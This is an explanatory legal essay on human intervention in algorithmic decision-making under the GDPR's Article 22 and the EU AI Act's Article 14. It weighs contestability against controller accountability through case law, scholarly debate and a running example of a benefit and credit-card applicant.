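# Contestability and accountability as two purposes of human intervention in algorithmic decision-making

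## What is human intervention in an algorithmic decision?

Human intervention in an algorithmic decision is the involvement of a person who has the authority and competence to change what the algorithm produced. Public bodies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a university place, and sometimes no member of staff looks at the case before the decision goes out. European law restricts this practice. For some decisions it requires a person to take part beforehand, while for others it requires only that one be available afterwards. The algorithm need not involve artificial intelligence. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) give the example of a fixed rule that turns a speed-camera reading into a fine. The Working Party was the joint advisory body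 of the EU's data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018.

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) traces the requirement for human intervention to two purposes. Intervention protects the control people have over decisions about them (contestability) and the control organisations have over the decisions they take (accountability). Both forms of control depend on what the law requires the human to do and when.

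Most of the relevant law is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), which has applied since 2018. It imposes duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and that makes the decision. It gives rights to the data subject, the person whose data the controller processes and whom the decision affects. When someone applies to a bank for a loan, the bank is the controller and the applicant is the data subject. A bank that relies on a credit agency's score must still be able to explain that score, and the reasoning behind it, to an applicant it turns down.

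*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) traces the idea to the French data protection act of 1978, which barred certain automated decisions that assessed a person's behaviour and defined their personality. The EU put a similar rule into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, but it was mostly unused. Article 22 of the GDPR is the current version.

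### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 gives the data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A step that merely prepares a decision does not count as one, and processing is solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in it before the decision takes effect.

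A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by refusing them housing benefit, cancelling their contract or denying them entry to a country. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. The Article 29 Working Party applied it to decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university admission, but not to most targeted advertising, such as a fashion advert shown to women of a certain age in Brussels. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

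Lawyers have long disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. A prohibition would stop the controller from automating the decision unless an exception applies, while a right to object would let it automate until somebody complains. Under the 1995 Directive, Belgium had chosen a prohibition and Sweden an opt-out. The word "right" favours the opt-out reading. The Working Party nevertheless read the paragraph as a general prohibition, partly because the preamble lists the circumstances in which such decisions "should be allowed", which makes little sense if they are allowed anyway. Dutch courts followed that reading, and so did the EU's Court of Justice in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.

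Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The data subject has given explicit consent.

The Working Party interpreted "necessary" narrowly. Efficiency alone does not make automation necessary, and a controller that could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method cannot use the contract exception. But the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need a machine to sift out the irrelevant ones. The preamble mentions the detection of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions.

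Paragraph 3 requires controllers that rely on the contract or consent exception to put safeguards in place. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express one's point of view, and to contest the decision. In June 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. The violations it found included the failure to provide these safeguards.

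Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. For those, paragraph 2 requires only "suitable measures". Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR does not specify which measures are suitable, and member states have taken different approaches. The Working Party thought that human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision should be the minimum here too, but this is guidance, and the Article's wording does not require it. The gap matters most for decisions by public authorities, since they are the most likely to act under a special law.

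Paragraph 4 adds a restriction for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. A controller may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must again have safeguards in place.

### Before the decision or after it

Under Article 22, a human can therefore intervene at two points. Prior review takes place before the decision has any effect, and the prohibition in paragraph 1 does not apply to a controller that provides it. Review on request takes place after an automated decision has taken effect, when the data subject asks for it under paragraph 3. The literature often calls prior review "human in the loop" and review on request "human out of the loop".

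The European Commission illustrated both in its 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence. In its examples, which Lazcoz and de Hert reproduce, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, while a machine may reject a credit card application as long as a human can review the rejection afterwards. The two cases differ in when the output takes effect.

Suppose Marta makes both applications in the same week. Both organisations rely on a file that confuses her with another person of the same name, who earns a good salary and has defaulted on a loan.

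At the benefits office, the algorithm marks Marta's application for refusal because of the salary, but this has no legal effect yet. A caseworker opens the file, sees that the employer's record has a different date of birth, and awards the benefit. Marta never learns that the algorithm had marked her application for refusal. If the caseworker instead reviews the case properly but misses the discrepancy, the refusal goes out as a human decision. Marta can then use whatever appeal the benefits law offers and ask for the correction of false data under the GDPR, but she cannot invoke paragraph 3 to demand human intervention, because formally a human has already intervened. She may not know this, since the GDPR gives her no specific right to learn that a human took part, or who it was.

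The bank's system refuses the credit card within seconds because of the default, and the refusal takes effect at once. Here the bank has to tell Marta that it decides automatically, give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences. She writes back with proof of her identity and asks for a review. An employee compares the documents with the file and approves the card. Marta has had a hearing, which Article 22 did not require the benefits office to give her. But she has gone without the card in the meantime, and nobody would have reviewed the refusal if she had not written. For this reason, the Article 29 Working Party recommended that controllers include in the refusal a link to the appeals process, a timescale for the review and a named contact.

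The White Paper's division between benefits and credit cards is a policy illustration, not the rule in the GDPR. Article 22 allows a member state to pass a law that lets a machine refuse benefits, as long as that law contains suitable safeguards. A bank may also choose to have its staff examine every credit card application before it answers.

### When intervention counts as "meaningful"

The Working Party wrote that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the algorithm's output without any actual influence on the result, it considers the decision still solely automated. An employee who only clicks "confirm" provides this kind of nominal review, or rubber-stamping.

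Human involvement counts as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, has the competence to do so, and considers all the relevant data. Marta's caseworker lacks the authority if only a supervisor can depart from the algorithm's proposal, and lacks the competence if nobody has taught the caseworker what the proposal is based on. If the screen shows only a risk score, the caseworker cannot consider all the relevant data.

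The Working Party applied almost the same test to review on request, but added that the reviewer should make a thorough assessment that includes any further information from the data subject. If prior review fails the test, the decision was solely automated and is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. When the failure is in review on request, the bank was allowed to automate the decision but has not provided the safeguard required in return.

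The guidelines leave much unspecified, including how many minutes a reviewer needs per case and how often a reviewer who is really deciding would be expected to disagree with the machine's output. Lazcoz and de Hert found that courts had accepted the standard although its content remained hard to define. Courts have since ruled on the meaning of "solely", and the Commission has proposed new wording for Article 22.

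Authority and competence may also not be enough, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because it came from the system, the process is in effect equivalent to an automated one. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as though it were operating on its own. This is practical advice, and the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, but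 it shows how an algorithm's output could still determine the decision even when the reviewer has every formal power to change it.

The GDPR's main tool for examining such problems in advance is the impact assessment, a documented study of risks and safeguards that Article 35 requires for risky processing. Article 35 is broader than Article 22. It covers systematic and extensive evaluations of people on which an organisation bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it omits the word "solely", which Article 22 includes. The Article 29 Working Party concluded that the duty also applies where a human takes the final decision. The benefits office in the example would therefore have to carry out an assessment, even though its caseworkers' involvement keeps it outside Article 22. The Working Party wanted the assessment to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

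### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR regulates the organisation that takes the decision, so it helps much less when the software itself makes intervention difficult, for instance by displaying a verdict without grounds. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

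According to the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
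- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the Working Party's test.

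Article 14 concerns the design of the product and the abilities of the overseer. Unlike Article 22, it does not let an affected person such as Marta demand that someone look at her case. It requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, and sets no standard for whether that awareness reduces the bias.

None of this applies yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review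 notes, and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so both of Marta's applications fall in areas it covers.

If the bank's scoring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. For an older system intended for public authorities, like the one at the benefits office, the provider and the office must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design doesn't change. Until then, Marta's claim to human intervention rests on the GDPR and national law.

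## Why say that human intervention has two purposes?

Article 22 of the GDPR requires human intervention but doesn't state its purpose. The preamble mentions errors and discrimination, but *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) finds no statement of the article's aims there or elsewhere in the regulation. This matters because intervention has to be meaningful, and nobody can tell whether a reviewer has done enough without knowing what the review should achieve.

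Lazcoz and de Hert looked for the answer in the history of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, because the GDPR's preparatory documents dealt mostly with profiling and its discriminatory effects. Their working paper of January 2022, a first draft of an article for the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*, relies on two explanations that the European Commission gave while the directive was under negotiation.

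### What the Commission feared in 1990 and 1992

The first explanation appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990), which accompanied the original draft of the directive that September. In the passage Lazcoz and de Hert quote, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in "participating in the making of decisions" that are important to them. Powerful public and private institutions were using extensive profiles of individuals. If an institution based a decision solely on someone's "data shadow", the picture of them that emerges from stored records, that person could no longer influence the decision.

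Lazcoz and de Hert here follow a 2017 study of the rule by the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave. Mendoza and Bygrave concluded that the main reason for Article 15 of the directive was concern that, as profiling spread, people would lose influence over decisions that significantly affected them. Lazcoz and de Hert compare people in this position to Joseph K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who faces an authority that neither gives reasons nor listens to any.

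The Commission published an amended draft in October 1992 with a different explanation. It was now worried about the official or employee who reads the computer's result. Thouvenin and colleagues quote its warning that the output of increasingly sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may attach too much weight to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

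The Commission concluded from this that nobody should have to accept an adverse decision that rests solely on an automatically generated personality profile. Software could assist, but human judgment had to have its place. For example, an employer could not reject a job-seeker solely because of the result of a computerised psychological test. A cash machine could still refuse a withdrawal that exceeded the customer's credit limit, since that involved no personality profile. The Commission accepted that a lender might approve loan applications automatically, but suggested that, if the score was negative, the lender hold back its answer until somebody had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

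### The argument step by step

Lazcoz and de Hert combine the two explanations. Set out in order, their argument runs as follows:

1. Human intervention under Article 22 must be meaningful, but the existing guidance does not fully settle what that means. The purpose of the intervention can help to settle it.
2. Article 22 descends from Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, so the reasons for the older rule throw light on the newer one.
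3. The Commission's underlying fear was that people would abdicate their responsibilities to machines.
4. When that happens, data subjects lose control over decisions that significantly affect them. Human intervention protects this control by making decisions contestable.
5. Controllers lose control too, because they adopt results that nobody has verified. Human intervention protects this control by making controllers accountable.
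6. For the data subject, intervention is only a means to the right to contest a decision, and many people are in no position to use that right.
7. For the controller, intervention is part of a general duty to comply with the GDPR and to demonstrate compliance. This duty does not depend on a complaint.
8. Lawmakers and regulators should therefore treat human intervention chiefly as a matter of accountability.

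The first five steps derive the two purposes, and the last three rank them. The ranking needs separate support because a rule can have two purposes without one being more important.

### Why the controller's side comes first

Lazcoz and de Hert call the right to contest the "backbone" of Article 22(3), and regard human intervention and the chance to express one's point of view as means of exercising it. When Marta asks the bank to review the refusal of her credit card, she wants the card. The employee is useful to her because they can look at her proof of identity and reverse the refusal.

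A means can still be indispensable, and Lazcoz and de Hert call intervention a precondition for control by the data subject. They rank it lower because they doubt that individuals can police automated decisions. They cite two points that Reuben Binns made in 2020. A successful challenge may take resources that some people have more of than others, so a system that relies on complaints can favour people who are already better off. People also have no incentive to challenge a decision in their favour. If the bank's system wrongly approves an applicant, the applicant will not complain, and no reviewer will see the error.

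The controller's side is based on the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for complying with the other data protection principles, including lawfulness, fairness and accuracy, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the core idea as someone taking control of the processing and being able to prove it with documents, policies and assessments. A bank that acts on scores nobody has checked has given up that control, even if every score happens to be right. Lazcoz and de Hert say this reason for human intervention is "usually forgotten", and they consider it the more important of the two.

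They add that nobody can tell from a single case whether a reviewer has succumbed to automation bias. A caseworker who confirms the algorithm's proposal may have followed it blindly, or may have studied the file and agreed. The difference shows only over many cases, and the controller has the records of those cases, while a data subject sees only one decision.

This is a good reason to make controllers collect the evidence. It is a weaker reason to put the controller's control above the data subject's, because the party best placed to make a safeguard work need not be the party it protects. The point about means also applies to controllers, who have no use for human review as an end in itself. Lazcoz and de Hert themselves describe it as an organisational measure, which is meaningful when the controller can show that its reviewers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing. The ranking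 therefore depends mostly on the claim that individual complaints are a poor way to keep automated decisions in order.

### A procedural right, or a duty

If that claim is correct, it makes little sense to wait for data subjects to ask for human intervention. Lazcoz and de Hert propose that the law treat it less as something each person may claim and more as "a procedural right that is part of the culture of accountability". The phrase is awkward because it leaves open who holds the right. They describe something closer to a duty, and at one point they refer to controllers' "human intervention duties".

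A bank illustrates the difference. If intervention is only an individual right, the bank needs a few employees to answer complaints, and they have little to do when few customers complain. If it is a procedural duty, the bank has to decide before it launches the system which decisions a person will review, at what stage and with what information. It records this in its impact assessment and keeps checking whether the reviewers have any effect. If it finds that they approve whatever the system proposes, it has to change how staff and software work together. If no change helps and none of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies, it has to stop making decisions this way, even if no customer has objected.

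Controllers would keep considerable freedom, because the GDPR does not prescribe a particular model of review. Lazcoz and de Hert favour trial and error, and they accept that EU law should look for better remedies if meaningful intervention proves impossible.

They would keep the individual right and add "meaningful" to paragraph 3, so that data subjects could insist on more than a token review. They also agree with critics who want the GDPR's rights to information about automated decisions to apply even when a human took part, which would help someone in Marta's position at the benefits office. A later article, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without such assessment could even make things worse for the people affected.

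Bygrave gives the individual right more weight than Lazcoz and de Hert do. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave considers the right to demand proper human review of a fully automated decision to be Article 22's most valuable achievement for fundamental rights. Bygrave notes that the right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that it may not cover decisions that a statute authorises. The two accounts differ partly because Bygrave asks what a person can claim, while Lazcoz and de Hert ask what would get controllers to comply.

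### Does the history show two purposes or one?

The two explanations fit together less neatly than the working paper suggests. The 1990 passage about data shadows does not mention abdication. The danger it describes could arise even if an institution's staff think hard about every profile, as long as they decide from the profile alone and never hear from the person.

The 1992 explanation concerns the conduct of decision-makers, but the remedy was again a protection for the individual. The Commission wanted more human judgment where the danger to the individual was greater. It did not argue that banks and employers needed help to keep control of their own decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert also say that the GDPR introduced the principle of accountability more than twenty years later, so the Commission can hardly have had it in mind.

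On the historical evidence alone, human intervention has one purpose, to protect people from bad treatment by automated systems. An institution can fail at this in two ways: it can shut out the person concerned, or its staff can stop thinking for themselves. Bygrave describes the origins of the rule in much this way, and sees the same basic fear for human dignity in the face of machine determinism behind each generation of these laws. More specifically, the concern is that humans should be able to "participate in, shape and retain responsibility for" decisions with a significant impact on other humans. Bygrave includes both participation and responsibility here without ranking them.

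Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, is closer to the 1990 explanation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account. A controller with excellent internal checks could still breach this rule by never asking for the person's views.

Lazcoz and de Hert have a better argument for two purposes than the historical one: each kind of control can exist without the other. Marta's benefits office kept control of its decision, since a caseworker examined the file, noticed the discrepancy in the dates of birth and could have justified the result to anyone who asked. But Marta had no say in the decision and did not know there had been a problem.

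At the bank, by contrast, Marta contested the refusal and got her card, so she regained control over the decision about her. But if the employee who approved the card told nobody else, the bank still does not know that its system confuses people who share a name. It will go on refusing them, and so has little control over its own decisions. A regulator that checked only whether customers can complain would miss this problem. If it checked only the quality of internal review, it would miss Marta's exclusion at the benefits office.

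EU law also permits such a reading. According to Thouvenin and colleagues, the Court of Justice looks mainly at a provision's wording, context and aims, and gives less weight to its drafting history. A lawyer may therefore interpret Article 22 in light of the GDPR's accountability principle, even though the drafters of the 1995 rule did not know that principle. This reading interprets the current law, and the 1992 text gives it only modest support.

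### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Whether a controller must provide human intervention before anyone asks for it depends on whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke, which has long been disputed. If it is a prohibition, an authority can fine a controller for automating a significant decision when no exception applies, even if the decision harmed nobody. If it is a right, the controller breaks the law only when it ignores an objection, but it still needs a way to make the decision without the machine when someone objects.

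The 1995 rule had left the same doubt. Thouvenin and colleagues list Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany among the countries that turned the rule into a prohibition. The United Kingdom instead gave people a right to object, and Italy prohibited some automated decisions while allowing objections to others.

The consent exception in Article 22(2) is the best argument for reading paragraph 1 as a prohibition. If paragraph 1 only let people object, those who were happy with an automated decision could say nothing, and the exception would have no function. The restriction on sensitive data in paragraph 4 also supports a prohibition, because it covers only decisions taken under one of the exceptions. If controllers could also automate decisions outside the exceptions until somebody objected, people's health data would have less protection there than under the exceptions.

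However, the wording of Article 22(1) plainly supports the other reading, since it is described as a right in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions. The GDPR also obliges controllers to tell people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If paragraph 1 prohibits such decisions, controllers must tell people about something they are not allowed to do. Defenders of the prohibition can reply that the duty concerns decisions that an exception permits. Thouvenin and colleagues object that the legislator would then have referred to paragraph 2, which contains the exceptions.

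Both camps appeal to the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, adopted in the same year as the GDPR. Its Article 11 explicitly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Some scholars infer that the GDPR should be read consistently with the directive. Thouvenin and colleagues think the difference in wording shows that the drafters knew how to write a prohibition and chose not to write one for controllers without police powers.

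Thouvenin and colleagues rely most on the AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. It would allow almost all uses of AI, including systems for recruitment and credit assessment, so they found it incoherent for the GDPR to prohibit decisions by the same systems. This argument is less convincing than their others, because a law that lets a company sell a credit-scoring system does not necessarily let a bank use it to refuse loans without human involvement.

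The text is so unclear that several experts have changed their minds. Thouvenin and Früh had read the article as a prohibition in 2018, and Thouvenin and colleagues say that Mendoza and Bygrave did too in their 2017 study. In the later chapter, Bygrave says the better view of the law as it stands is that it gives data subjects a right to exercise at their discretion. But an Austrian court and two Dutch courts assumed a prohibition without explaining why, and the Court of Justice has since confirmed that reading in SCHUFA.

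This outcome helps Lazcoz and de Hert, who had assumed a prohibition from the start. Under a prohibition, the controller has to arrange human intervention, or find an exception, before it decides. Under the other reading, human intervention would have been little more than an individual right. The benefits office could have let the machine refuse Marta's application and waited to see whether she objected.

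Article 22's position in the GDPR is harder to reconcile with their ranking. It is in Chapter III, "Rights of the data subject". Thouvenin and colleagues argue that a general prohibition would have fitted better in Chapter II, after the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9. Chapter II also contains the accountability principle. Chapter III includes some duties for controllers, such as the duty to inform people about how their data are used, but these support the rights in that chapter.

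The placement suggests that the legislator requires human intervention for the data subject's sake. This does not mean that data subjects have to enforce it. A restaurant must keep its kitchen clean for its diners' sake, whether or not any of them complain. Lazcoz and de Hert's ranking is persuasive if it concerns who should make intervention work. But if it means that the controller's control matters more than the data subject's, the structure of the GDPR counts against it.

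### Do dignity and accuracy need purposes of their own?

Lawyers have proposed other reasons for regulating automated decisions. Thouvenin and colleagues examine human dignity, the quality of decisions, fairness and transparency. Lazcoz and de Hert fit each of these into their scheme. Transparency gives data subjects the information they need to influence a decision, so it belongs with contestability. Fairness is one of the principles a controller is accountable for. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that human decisions are biased too, and that discrimination law already applies to both people and machines.

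Accuracy is also one of the data protection principles, and Lazcoz and de Hert treat it as part of accountability. Thouvenin and colleagues doubt that it can justify a general rule in favour of human decisions. They think lawmakers in the 1990s assumed that machines make worse decisions than people, and that this assumption is no longer true in general. People get tired, rely on rules of thumb and have biases, and automated systems already outperform them in many fields. If accuracy were the only aim, the law should require a human only where one improves the result. Lazcoz and de Hert come close to accepting this, because they regard human involvement as meaningless if it makes decisions neither fairer nor more accurate.

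But contesting a decision can improve accuracy too. Marta's complaint corrected an error as effectively as the caseworker's check did. Decisions can also be accurate without being accountable. A bank might turn down exactly the applicants who would have defaulted, using a score that it cannot explain or defend. Lazcoz and de Hert themselves note that an accurate output can be unfair or even unlawful. Accuracy is better understood as a result that both kinds of control can improve than as a third purpose.

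Dignity is more difficult. Lazcoz and de Hert connect it with contestability because they think it lies in exercising influence over the decision. On this view, a person with real power to change a decision has the dignity that the law should protect, even if a machine decided first. Thouvenin and colleagues are sceptical of the "object formula", the idea that a machine's decision turns a person into a mere object. They point out that humans set up or approve the machine's rules, and that humans can treat people as objects too. If dignity is the concern, they would rather let people choose whether a human or a machine decides than prohibit machines from deciding.

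Other writers expect more of human intervention than influence. Robbins and Henschke, quoted by Lazcoz and de Hert, argue that an algorithm should not by itself put someone on a no-fly list if its decisions cannot be explained. In their view, taking away someone's rights involves a moral judgment, and only people can answer for such judgments. On that reasoning, the state owes the traveller a human decision-maker even if the traveller can appeal afterwards and the state can document that its procedure was accurate and lawful. Anyone who accepts this has a reason for human intervention that neither contestability nor accountability, as the GDPR defines it, fully covers.

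## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

Article 22(3) of the GDPR grants the right to contest an automated decision in a few words and doesn't describe how a contest should run. Administrative law, which governs challenges to decisions by officials, has had much longer to work out the details. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, took the Australian system as a model for algorithmic decisions. It provides for notice, a fair hearing, a statement of reasons, several kinds of review and a range of remedies. For Marta, whose credit card application the bank's system refused, a similar process would have six steps:

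1. Marta learns that the bank has refused her and that a machine took the decision. If she doesn't know about the machine, she won't know that she can ask for a human.
2. She understands the grounds. Otherwise she has to guess, and may send in payslips when the problem is somebody else's default.
3. She states her case and adds evidence that the system did not have. If the bank's form only lets her correct her income, the reviewer will never hear about the mistaken identity.
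4. Her case reaches a reviewer who can change the outcome. A call-centre employee who can only read the refusal back to her is no use.
5. She receives a new decision with reasons that respond to her points. If the bank merely replies that it stands by its decision, she can't tell whether anyone compared her documents with the file.
6. She can appeal to someone outside the bank. Without this step, the bank has the last word on its own mistake.

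Each step depends on the ones before it, so small losses add up. If nine people in ten get past each step, only about half get past all six.

Real systems have failed at several of these points. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical model to evaluate its teachers and dismissed some of them based on the results. The company behind the model treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not find out how it calculated their scores. Twelve of them and their union argued successfully in court that this violated their constitutional right to due process, as Lyons and colleagues recount. Lyons and colleagues also describe a 2018 survey of social media users, in which people who had appealed against the removal of their posts complained that they got no instructions, no reply or no access to a human.

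A hearing can also be too narrow if it considers only the factors an algorithm used. Suppose the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", and an algorithm measures this by a fixed set of factors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in the US government, recommends letting applicants present other factors relevant to the legal standard. Otherwise, the algorithm's factors in effect replace the law's criteria.

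A person also needs the right kind of appeal. In Australia, a merits reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can replace it with a new one. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and if it finds a fault, it can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Someone in Marta's position needs a merits review, because a bank can follow a lawful procedure and still have the wrong person's file.

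### The explanation a controller owes

In the dispute behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming it had a trade secret to protect.

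The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the Austrian court held that she could not understand from this how the agency had calculated her score. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court that heard the case found clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for poor credit.

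The court's expert thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead required the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. It reasoned that people have a right to this information mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest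 the decision, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it.

This would work well for Marta. If the bank tells her that it would have approved the card if her file had shown no default, and she uses her separate right to a copy of her data, she can see that the default isn't hers. A formula would not have helped her. It is less clear that the standard would help an applicant whose data are correct but who thinks the bank gives too much weight to her address. A short explanation can also be untrue, and the person who receives it may have no way to find out. In CK's case, the Court required the agency to explain any difference between the result it had reported to her and the one it had produced, but she had to sue to bring that difference to light.

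The Court ruled that a controller must give any information it considers a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the data subject may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state may not decide in advance a question that depends on the individual case.

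So a claim of secrecy no longer settles the matter, though a data subject may still lose because of documents that only the judge has read. A person also needs stamina to get this far. More than five years passed between CK's first victory and the Court's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

Stewart (2026) argues that even a good explanation is not enough to contest a decision without access to evidence. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 knows what the decision was based on, but cannot check the score, see what result other data would have produced, or gather evidence against it. Stewart identifies five ways contestation can fail and finds that most reforms address only one, opacity. In 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, people without access to the evidence almost never won, and those with access still needed a legal rule that made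 the decision unlawful. Few disputes reach a court, and judges may be quicker to deny evidence to people with weak claims, so these cases don't prove that access would have changed the outcome. They do suggest that understanding the grounds for a decision and being able to dispute them are separate problems.

### Is contesting more than asking for a human?

Article 22(3) lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Legal scholars disagree about how these rights relate to each other. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that people should be able to invoke each right separately, and that someone who has obtained human intervention need not always bring a legal challenge as well, depending on the costs and the chance of success.

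*The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2022) rejects this reading. It treats the right to contest as the core remedy, and human intervention as the minimum a controller must provide towards it. On this view, transparency also serves the remedy, so how much a controller must disclose depends on what a person needs to challenge the outcome. Bayamlıoğlu's earlier paper, *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions* (2018), lists four things a person needs to know: the data that went into the decision, the norms the system applies, the context and further implications of the decision, and who is accountable for it. In Marta's case, these might be the recorded default, a rule that the bank refuses anyone with a recent default, the effect of a refusal on her later applications, and the roles of the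 bank and the credit agency.

Some of this information may be too technical for Marta to use, or too sensitive for the bank to release. Bayamlıoğlu therefore distinguishes two layers of transparency. The first is information that a person can read and understand, such as the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The second covers arrangements that open the system to scrutiny by others, including interpretable design, institutional oversight and software that tests algorithms. The Court's ruling on trade secrets has elements of both, since a judge can examine information that is withheld from the data subject.

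Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, sharply distinguishes contesting a decision from obtaining human intervention. Suppose a qualified bank employee checks that the software ran correctly in Marta's case and confirms her refusal without ever speaking to her. Sarra would accept this as human intervention, but not as an answer to a contest. The word "contest" comes from *litis contestatio*, the stage of a Roman lawsuit when the parties called on witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute for judgment. Sarra derives three requirements from this history: the right to be heard, the right to present evidence, and a decision by someone equally distant from both sides.

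On this view, the controller has to create something like a small tribunal inside its own organisation, faster and less formal than a court but no less protective. The requirement of equal distance is difficult to meet because a bank employee who reviews the bank's refusals is paid by one of the parties, and Article 22(3) requires only intervention "on the part of the controller". The most a bank can realistically offer is a reviewer who had no part in building the system and whose bonus doesn't depend on upholding its decisions, so Marta has to go outside the bank for real independence.

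Sarra also argues that nobody can define a sufficient explanation in advance, because it depends on what the person disputes. A description of how the software reached its result may not show why the bank was justified in acting on it. The Court of Justice, by contrast, wants people to understand the reasons before they contest. The two positions are compatible if the explanation comes in stages. Marta needs to hear about the default before she can dispute anything. Once she says it isn't hers, the bank has to explain how it matched the record to her, which it had no reason to do in the first letter.

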